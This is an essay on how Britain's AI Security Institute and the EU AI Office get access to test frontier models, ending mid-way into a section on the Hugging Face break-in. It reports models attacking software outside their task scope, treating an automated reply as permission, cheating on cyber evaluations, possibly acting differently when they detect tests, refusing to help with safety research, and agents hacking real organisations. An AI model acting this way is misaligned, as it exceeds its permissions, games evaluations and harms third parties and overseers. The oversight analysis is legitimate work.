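Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body, set up in 2023, that tests advanced AI models, often before their public release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes it as the best-funded government agency doing this work. AI developers give AISI access voluntarily, unlike states with nuclear safeguards agreements, which are legally required to admit inspectors. Most of these developers are American, so AISI also depends on the goodwill of the United States government, as became clear in September 2026.

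### How the agreements developed

At a summit in November 2023, developers agreed to testing before release. But in 2024 a parliamentary committee found that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models before release (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). The committee asked the next government to name any company that had refused.

Access then improved. According to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute had published results on four large language models and run several pre-release tests by October 2024. Later that year, AISI and its American counterpart published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. AISI announced a wider collaboration with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a new one with Microsoft in May 2026. The American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has its own agreements with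 developers.

None of this gave AISI any legal rights. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the government planned to give it statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Oversight at the point of use does little to address a model that nobody outside the company is using yet.

### What testers receive, and for how long

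AISI's best-documented arrangement is with OpenAI. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of a company announcement, describes work that AISI began in May 2025 on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, covering ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. AISI had in-depth access and custom configurations, and met with OpenAI roughly once a week. A custom configuration can let testers, unlike customers, switch off one layer of protection to find out whether the next one holds.

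AISI has also tested unfinished models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They confirmed no sabotage, but the snapshot and an earlier model, Sonnet 4.5, frequently refused to help with such research. A developer that learns of such refusals before release can still change the model.

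"Access" covers several things that a company can grant separately. Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to the model, information about it, and time.

Testers' access to a model can be divided into three levels by depth. Black-box access lets testers question the model and study its answers. Grey-box access also lets them see some of its internal signals and train it further on their own data. White-box access lets them see all of those signals and change them. The term "black-box" is slightly misleading, because this level can include access to checkpoints, a version of the model without safeguards and the model's written reasoning.

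The information a company can give evaluators covers the training data, the planned deployment, the company's own test results and its safeguards. A company can share very little of this and still say it has cooperated. OpenAI once assured METR, an American non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. A more generous company would hand over full test reports and transcripts, which evaluators could check for themselves.

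| Aspect | Least | Most | Example from AISI's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | None before release | All internal signals, with the ability to change them | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber filters off |
| Information about it | General assurances and lists | Full test reports, transcripts and details of training data | Roughly weekly meetings with OpenAI in 2025 |
| Time | None before release | More than 20 working days | Less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

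The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones, and tend to find only the obvious problems. A longer period requires more supervision from the developer and may delay the release, and the model may change so much during testing that the results no longer describe what customers get.

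A simple example with invented numbers shows why a few weeks matter. Suppose that a model does something dangerous in 1% of runs and that a team can complete 50 runs a week. The chance that the team sees the behaviour at least once is:

after one week: 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39%

after four weeks: 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 87%

The team could run more copies at once, but somebody still has to read the transcripts and work out what happened.

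Charnock and colleagues combine access and information into three levels. AL1, with black-box access and minimal information, might suit a minor update. AL2, with grey-box access and substantial information, might suit a large jump in capability. They suggest AL3, with white-box access and comprehensive information, for cases such as a release decision that depends on the results. A worldwide pause would be a much larger decision than one company's release, so by the same reasoning the body deciding on it would want AL3. Public accounts of AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra describe switched-off filters and transcripts of the model's reasoning, which are forms of black-box access.

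### Who sees the results

The British government keeps even the list of tested models confidential. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access as Google DeepMind had given for its Gemini 3 model. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to say in his answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When asked about xAI's Grok in March, Narayan (2026) cited "commercial and security sensitivities".

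As a result, an outsider who finds no AISI report on a model can't tell whether the model passed, whether it failed, or whether AISI ever had access to it. As in the earlier example of five tests and one disclosed result, a deciding body that relied on AISI's publications would not know how many results were missing.

AISI publishes a good deal, including studies of individual models and a report on general trends based on two years of evaluations. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the trends report describes what models can do in controlled tests and does not assess real-world risks. Ministers can learn results sooner, and TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, had one set of findings before AISI published them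 in December 2026.

MPs have had more difficulty. Liam Byrne (2026) complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, in the letter *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that his committee had asked for a meeting in July and had no confirmation until September. AISI then proposed a date when MPs would be away. If a committee of Britain's own Parliament has to wait two months to have a meeting confirmed, an international body with no authority over AISI could hardly count on seeing its confidential results.

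### Testing what a model can do

AISI measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on a range called The Last Ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* describes the range as a small, weakly defended network. AISI found continued improvement on self-contained hacking puzzles and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

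Within days, UK ministers cited AISI's finding that the model was substantially more capable at cyber offence than its predecessors. Their *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) was dated 15 April, the week after Anthropic announced the model. A company has commercial reasons to describe its new product as unusually powerful, and AISI had nothing to sell, so AISI's finding was more useful to the government than the announcement.

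The test did not show how the model would do against a better-defended network, and AISI built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra both took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

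| Model | Result on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Between the two Astra models, the time fell by 64% and the cost by 61%. TRT Haber reports 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 for GPT-6.2 Astra, presumably for its fastest run. AISI's staff had planned to use the range for several months. A deciding body would want this kind of comparison between successive models. It would also want to know that the government's best test had stopped distinguishing between them by success or failure as soon as AISI used it.

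The results are weaker evidence about real organisations. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. However, AISI noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the models' performance. The NCSC's Peter Haigh warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and that customers got the model with stricter safeguards.

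The scores themselves can also be unreliable. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which is another reason to insist on transcripts.

### Testing what a model does without permission

AISI's most important finding about GPT-6 Astra was that it sometimes attacked software outside the scope of its task. AISI tested for this before the model's release by giving it security tasks in a simulated environment. It looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people's systems depend on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5.

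Unclear instructions might have explained this, so AISI rewrote them to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It had often requested permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

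OpenAI had published a more reassuring result with the model on 3 September. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that Astra is better aligned than Sol, meaning that it follows its developers' intentions more closely. OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

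The two results are compatible, because a model can behave better across a wide range of ordinary coding work and worse in a particular kind of situation. AISI had built its test around failures seen in earlier incidents. But anyone who had only OpenAI's account would have concluded that this sort of behaviour had become less common, whereas on AISI's test it was more than four times as common as with Sol. This is the best evidence from Britain that an outside tester can find something the developer's own summary does not convey.

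AISI could not establish how often Astra would do this outside a simulation. The model may have noticed signs that its surroundings were artificial and changed its behaviour. AISI had also switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity. After reading the transcripts and comparing earlier incidents, AISI concluded only that the model might attempt the same thing in reality. Tests built from past incidents also tend to miss new kinds of failure, which AISI called an urgent and open technical question.

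The public learned all this on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release. Getting the results confidentially beforehand is enough for a company deciding whether to release a model, but other governments would have had to make their own decisions without them.

### September 2026: access withdrawn

British politicians had worried about losing access for some time. In June the United States temporarily restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a minister's statement to the House of Lords that AISI had tested both models before their release. The following month Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, warned that Britain could lose access to critical technology "at the whim" of its partners (*Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities*).

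On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards available only to approved partners. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic did not submit the model to AISI, though similar American organisations had access. Anthropic had never before left AISI out of its testing before release. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift, and Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes a fear that Washington alone would review frontier models. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra only the week before.

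AISI confirmed the loss of access in a letter to Parliament. According to The Indian Express, AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The restriction therefore applied to AISI as it did to every other foreign organisation, whatever the quality of its work or its relations with Anthropic.

The explanation became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Two days before Politico's story, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly,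 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Burnham was in New York that week to promote AISI as a leader in AI safety, according to Business Standard.

A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official also gave "because they're American companies" as a reason for the request, and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The first reason is about safety and could justify a short delay, whereas the second is a claim of authority that would justify a delay of any length. The statement about existing policy is hard to assess because AISI had tested Astra before its release, so either the United States had finished its own review first or it had not applied the policy strictly.

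It is also uncertain whether the request caused Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request, but Bloomberg reported that the company gave AISI no explanation. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access as quickly as possible. The White House made a request, and no one has reported that it issued an order. Anthropic still had good reason to comply, because the government had restricted its models in June.

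### October 2026 and afterwards

On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was again evaluating the latest models. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, citing the Telegraph, attributes the White House's reversal to Narayan's lobbying. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

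Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported American request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so naming a Google model did not show that AISI had regained the access it had lost. There is now better evidence for OpenAI, because AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. The evidence for Anthropic is less clear. AISI's publications up to late October include further work on Mythos 5 but no test of Mythos 5.1. AISI doesn't announce every test, so it may still have tested that model.

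At the end of November AISI wrote to Burnham about the general direction of the technology, and he read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs. In the passage quoted in LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*, AISI said it believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, AISI also wrote that it knew of no reliable evidence that existing safety methods would be sufficient for much more powerful systems, and that signs of AI systems improving themselves without human involvement might appear only after the process had begun.

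A deciding body might receive advice much like this. The advice is a serious warning from people who have tested many unreleased models, but it includes no date or threshold for acting, and the body could not check the confidential evidence behind it. Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee and said he would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek agreement on independent checks of developers. President Trump has rejected worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme".

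### Whether legal powers would do better

The obvious remedy is a law requiring developers to submit their models. It would stop a company from refusing quietly, and it could oblige AISI to publish a list of what it had tested. Defenders of the voluntary system can reply that compulsion might reduce cooperation. A law can require a company to hand over a model by a certain date, but it is much harder to write one that makes engineers explain why a filter failed, build a custom configuration and join a weekly call. A company that feels threatened may also let its lawyers decide how little to provide.

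This argument has some merit, because the useful findings about safeguards came from that sort of close contact. But the voluntary system has also sometimes produced only minimal access, as when AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A legal duty to provide a model for 20 working days need not prevent developers from offering more. In nuclear inspection, for example, states have legal duties to the IAEA, and inspectors still learn more from those that cooperate.

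More seriously, a British law would not have solved the problem of September 2026. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to anyone there. If Britain had required access to the model by law while the White House asked Anthropic to withhold it, the company would have had to refuse one government, and the United States can do it far more damage. An international body would be in the same position unless the developer's home state had agreed to let it share the evidence.

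### The security case for limiting access

It was reasonable for American officials to want to go first. A model that can find ways into a well-defended network is useful to anyone who has it, and a government might want to repair its own systems before more people could use the model. The models testers can learn most from are also the most dangerous to share. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use a safeguards-off model in a cyberattack, and that deeper access can reveal trade secrets or help someone reconstruct parts of the model. Experts at the meeting recorded by RUSI also named stolen passwords as a risk, but concluded that testers now need deeper access than before.

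AISI has had an accident of its own. It tests models with some filters disabled and with open internet access to find out what they could do for an attacker, according to its *Incident Report*. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that AISI ran one challenge 122 times on 28 July 2026 and that in 10 of those runs an agent acted without permission against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest. AISI had meant the agents to attack only a simulated network but, according to OpenAI, had not explicitly told them how they could and could not use the internet. AISI disclosed the incident and later described changes to its security.

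Every additional organisation that holds a model without safeguards is another place where this can happen. That is a reason to limit the number of testers and inspect their precautions, but not obviously to limit them to one country. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar accidents in their own evaluations that summer, so keeping the models inside the companies would not have removed the danger. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and think that companies can reduce the risk. Testers can work on the developer's premises, or through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, and use accounts that expire and record their activity.

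A rule that the home state tests first could also work if developers allowed enough time for both reviews. If outsiders get only one week before release and American agencies use all of it, AISI can't test the model until after it is released. A fixed time limit on the first review would prevent this but delay the release.

AISI can study open-weight models in as much depth as it likes without anyone's permission, because their developers publish the weights. In 2026 it found that recent open models matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A tester shut out by every American company could therefore still learn roughly what their models had been able to do about half a year before. It would not learn how a particular closed model behaves, or anything about models the companies had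 not yet released.

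## The European Union's legal powers and its wait for Mythos

Britain tests AI models by agreement with their developers, whereas the European Union has a law that obliges developers to cooperate. The Artificial Intelligence Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, applies in all 27 member states, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces its rules on the most capable models. The Commission can demand evidence from a developer, fine it for withholding it and take its model off the European market. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, these are among the most far-reaching powers that any government has claimed over frontier AI. Yet in 2026 the EU negotiated for more than three months for access to one Anthropic model, and by the time it succeeded, Anthropic had launched a newer version that the EU could not test.

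### What the Commission can demand

The Act's rules on general-purpose models, meaning those that can do many different tasks, took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which in practice are the most capable ones, must also evaluate those models, reduce their risks, protect them from cyberattack and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission's AI Office supervises compliance.

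Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents that a developer has to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 91* requires each request to state its purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" answers. If the Commission asked for every test of a model, a developer that sent one clean result out of five would be breaking the law even if that result was accurate. The same answer would be complete if the Commission had asked only about that one test.

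The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the information from Article 91 is insufficient to judge compliance, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It may ask for access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is a connection through which software sends questions to a model and receives its answers.

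Source code mainly describes how to build and run a model, whose abilities depend on its weights, so seeing the code is not the deepest access possible. "Further appropriate technical means" could include weights, checkpoints or a safeguards-off model, although the article mentions none of them. More detailed rules on the means of access, the choice of experts and the handling of confidential information came into force on 10 August 2026, according to *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a page by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. Unlike nuclear inspectors, who go to the plant, Commission officials cannot enter a company's premises under either article and have to wait for the company to open a connection.

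The Commission is in a stronger position than the IAEA in one respect. Its AI Office must consult a board of member states before an evaluation but does not need their consent, so no single government can block the evaluation, whereas any permanent member of the UN Security Council can block a penalty.

Outside scientists can also prompt the Commission to act. Under Article 90, a panel of 60 independent experts can alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert needs a simple majority and allows the Commission to demand information, evaluate the model and request measures. If a third of its members agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information the panel needs for its own work. The Commission still decides whether to act, and the experts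 cannot compel a company to do anything. The UN's scientific panel has no comparable route to company data.

Article 93 contains the Commission's strongest measures, which allow it to require a developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. On 11 September 2026, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously publicly raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

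A developer that recalled a model from Europe could keep selling it elsewhere and training its successor, so a recall would not amount to a pause. The Commission might argue that its power to demand that a developer reduce risk extends to training, but the article does not mention training and nobody has tested the argument.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. A company can incur a fine by refusing information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a measure under Article 93. The percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million and equals about eleven days' revenue. The calculation uses the previous financial year, so a company whose revenue had tripled since then would earn the maximum fine back in less than four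 days. Some developers might pay that to keep a model secret, but losing all their European customers would probably worry them more.

### What developers must report on their own initiative

Some evidence should reach the AI Office without a request. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Act gives them at most two weeks. This helps with the undeclared fourth model, because a company that didn't report it could be breaking the law. The Commission would still have to find out about the model, perhaps from an employee using the AI Office's new reporting tool.

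Most leading developers have also signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that they can follow to show they comply with the Act. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta did not sign but must still obey the Act. Signatories to the chapter on safety and security agree to send the AI Office three main kinds of document.

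| Document | Contents | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | How the company assesses risks and which levels it accepts | Five working days after the company confirms it |
| Model report | The risk assessment, the test results and the reasons for going ahead | By the time the model goes on the market |
| First report of a serious incident | What happened and how the model was involved | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

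The model report would be the most useful of these to a deciding body, because it should contain internal results and the company's own reasoning. But it may arrive only when the model goes on sale, too late for a pause to prevent its training. Signatories also promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This commits them to pause under certain conditions, but each company defines those conditions and decides whether they are met.

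The deadlines for reporting incidents are short, but they start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so a company that does not notice what its agents are doing faces no deadline.

### Four months of questions

The Commission's powers took effect just after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had hacked into other organisations, including Hugging Face, during testing. Both companies had briefed the Commission by 31 July, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Financial Express.

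The first legal demands followed, probably on 24 August. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) was already reporting the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

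The Commission sent companies two sets of questions, one about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and the other about copyright and training data. Borak reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests covering both subjects. Mondaq applies the figure of 30 only to the copyright questions, which went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks. If Mondaq is right, the number of companies that had to answer the safety questions is unknown. Some leading developers may not have received any. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had left some out because it was already in close dialogue with them.

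In October the AI Office turned to the summer's incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office had judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, whether humans can still monitor them, and recursive self-improvement.

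The Commission sent both companies further questions on 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports the reasons Virkkunen gave journalists in Lisbon. The companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission had no overall view and wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. It had learned of some from the press. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

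By then the Commission had held its powers for three months, and it was still trying to establish how many incidents there had been. Asking for a total was sensible, because an official can do so without knowing about any particular case. But the total can be no more accurate than the company's own monitoring, so if its logs are incomplete, the company can answer honestly, avoid a fine and still give the wrong number.

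The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson responded that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, according to Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. By then the Commission had announced no evaluation under Article 92, no restriction on a model and no fine.

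The Commission can defend this pace. It calls technical dialogue with developers its "first tool of choice", and a company that answers questions willingly may disclose more than one preparing for a court case. The Act also encourages this order, because the Commission can carry out an evaluation to judge compliance only after information requests have proved insufficient. But that condition does not apply to an evaluation of systemic risk, and the Commission could have started one in August.

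A shortage of staff may be part of the explanation. In June, 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. There is also a political risk, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra between the first requests and the replies of 24 November. A deciding body that depended on this process would have been reading about the behaviour of models that the company had already replaced.

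### How the EU got access to Mythos 5

Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026. The model was so good at finding security flaws that the company offered it only to selected institutions, which were to find and fix weaknesses before attackers could use them. No EU agency received it.

OpenAI was more forthcoming. On 11 May, according to the Croatian news site tportal, Regnier said that OpenAI was offering access to its models on its own initiative, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not yet led to concrete talks about access. Mint reported that the EU obtained OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber the same month. The public praise for OpenAI may also have been meant to put pressure on Anthropic.

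In late May Anthropic proposed giving access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Months of negotiation followed over the type and scope of that access, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Anthropic told the Commission that it needed the US government's permission, so European officials also had to negotiate with Washington. The American restrictions of June complicated the talks further.

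On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released to selected partners in June, and credited "constructive engagement" with the company. ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched nine days earlier. According to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026), ENISA also had GPT-6 Astra by then, so it could at least compare models from two developers.

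BDM, a French technology site, says that ENISA obtained Mythos 5 under Article 55 of the AI Act. That is doubtful, because Article 55 sets out developers' duties, while regulators' right of access is in Article 92. Neither Regnier nor Anthropic suggested that the Commission had used Article 92. Which article applied affects what the EU could have done if Anthropic had refused.

| | ENISA's access to Mythos 5 | An evaluation under Article 92 |
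|---|---|---|
| Basis | Agreement with Anthropic | Legal request from the Commission |
| Who sets the terms | Both sides, subject to American permission | The Commission, within the Act's rules |
| Who tests | The EU's cybersecurity agency | The AI Office or experts whom the Commission appoints |
| Purpose | Cybersecurity testing | Judging compliance or investigating any systemic risk |
| If the company refuses | No penalty | A fine of up to 3% of turnover |

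The law may still have influenced the negotiations. In June, Virkkunen had pointed out that access to models would become mandatory, where necessary, from August, Agence Europe reported. Anthropic granted access less than six weeks after the powers took effect. But the United States had eased its restrictions in the meantime, which could explain the timing equally well.

Britain's AISI had no legal powers but tested Mythos 5 before its release, while the EU's ENISA got the model three months after release. Neither got access to Mythos 5.1. The comparison is not a fair test of law against cooperation, because the EU's powers were not yet in force for most of those three months and AISI had been testing Anthropic's models since 2024. But it does suggest that a tester's experience and relationship with a company can matter more than a legal right the tester has not used.

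### Models that never reach the European market

Whether the Commission could have demanded Mythos 5.1 depends on how far the Act covers models that nobody in Europe can buy. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces alongside Article 92, leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it for use in the EU in the course of business, even for free. Another clause excludes research, testing and development before that point from the whole Act.

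Constantin cites lawyers who conclude that the research exemption leaves the AI Office with no power over testing. On this view, if an agent breaks out during an internal test of an unreleased model, the company may have broken laws against hacking but not the AI Act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the summer's incidents as a test of whether the AI Act covers such cases.

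The Commission disagrees. Virkkunen said in October that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, and parts of the Act support her. Developers have to notify the Commission while a model is in development, which would be odd if the Act applied only after release. Article 55 also requires them to assess and reduce risks that arise from development, as well as from sale and use. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could then penalise a company for poor precautions without claiming authority over the research itself.

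*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* points out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act uses this phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, with human participants and official approval, so it is a poor fit for an accident, even one in which an agent leaves the laboratory and attacks a real company.

The Commission's reading is fairly convincing for a model later sold in Europe, because the duty to assess risks during development then applies to a product that the Act clearly covers. The reading is weaker for a model that stays inside the company. According to a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act), a developer's own model does not count as placed on the market if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to its products and do not affect people's rights. A company that relied on an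 unreleased model to write the code for its products, or to train the models it sold, might struggle to call it inessential. The courts have not ruled on these questions.

| Where the model is | Whether the Commission can demand evidence about it |
|---|---|
| On sale in the EU | Yes |
| With a few selected partners in the EU | Probably, since limited or free supply can count as placing on the market |
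| In training, with a European release planned | Disputed, but the developer must at least notify the Commission |
| In use only inside the company | Disputed, and harder for the Commission unless the model is essential to products |
| Available only outside the EU | Probably not |

Mythos 5.1 seems to belong in the last row, since according to Anthropic nobody outside the United States had it. The Commission could threaten to restrict Anthropic's other models, but the Act does not let it penalise a company for declining to sell something in Europe.

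A company can therefore stay largely outside the Commission's reach by keeping a model off the market. Virkkunen said in October that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. That is reasonable advice for protecting the public from the model's users, but a developer could follow it and still use its most dangerous model internally, perhaps to help build the next one. A deciding body would have most reason to ask about that model, but the Commission's right to see it is weakest while it is only used internally.

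The AI Office appears to have noticed the gap. In November it invited proposals for a workshop on embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* includes the question of what these evaluators should be able to see, with models used only within the company, training data and incident records as examples. The workshop will take place in January 2027 and only gather opinions. But if experts agree on what good practice requires, that could help the Office argue that a developer without such evaluators has not assessed its risks properly.

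### What the Commission could share with others

If the Commission obtained evidence of a dangerous model, Article 78 would limit what it could pass on. The article, reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, and public and national security. Officials may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it once they no longer need it. That protects developers, but the Commission might already have deleted an old checkpoint or log by the time another body wanted to compare it with a newer one.

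The Commission may exchange confidential information with regulators in countries outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. Britain or Japan could qualify. The article that allows this refers only to the authorities of individual countries, so a worldwide body would probably need a new legal arrangement before it could read a developer's files.

The article leaves the Commission free to issue warnings. The Commission could tell a deciding body that it considered a model dangerous without handing over the tests behind that judgement, and the body would have to trust the Commission. Governments outside Europe might not trust it, particularly the American government, which already suspects the EU of using its laws against American companies. But if the rules allowed the files to go to an organisation with American and Chinese members, developers would have a stronger reason to resist the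 Commission's requests.

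## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and what outsiders learned

Before the European Commission sent OpenAI formal questions about the summer's incidents, three outside researchers had spent six days in the company's offices reading records of the best-known one, the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had invited them and could have refused them access. They published an account of what the company's AI agents did when they broke in, and described in unusual detail which records they had received, when, and on what terms.

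### What OpenAI noticed, and when

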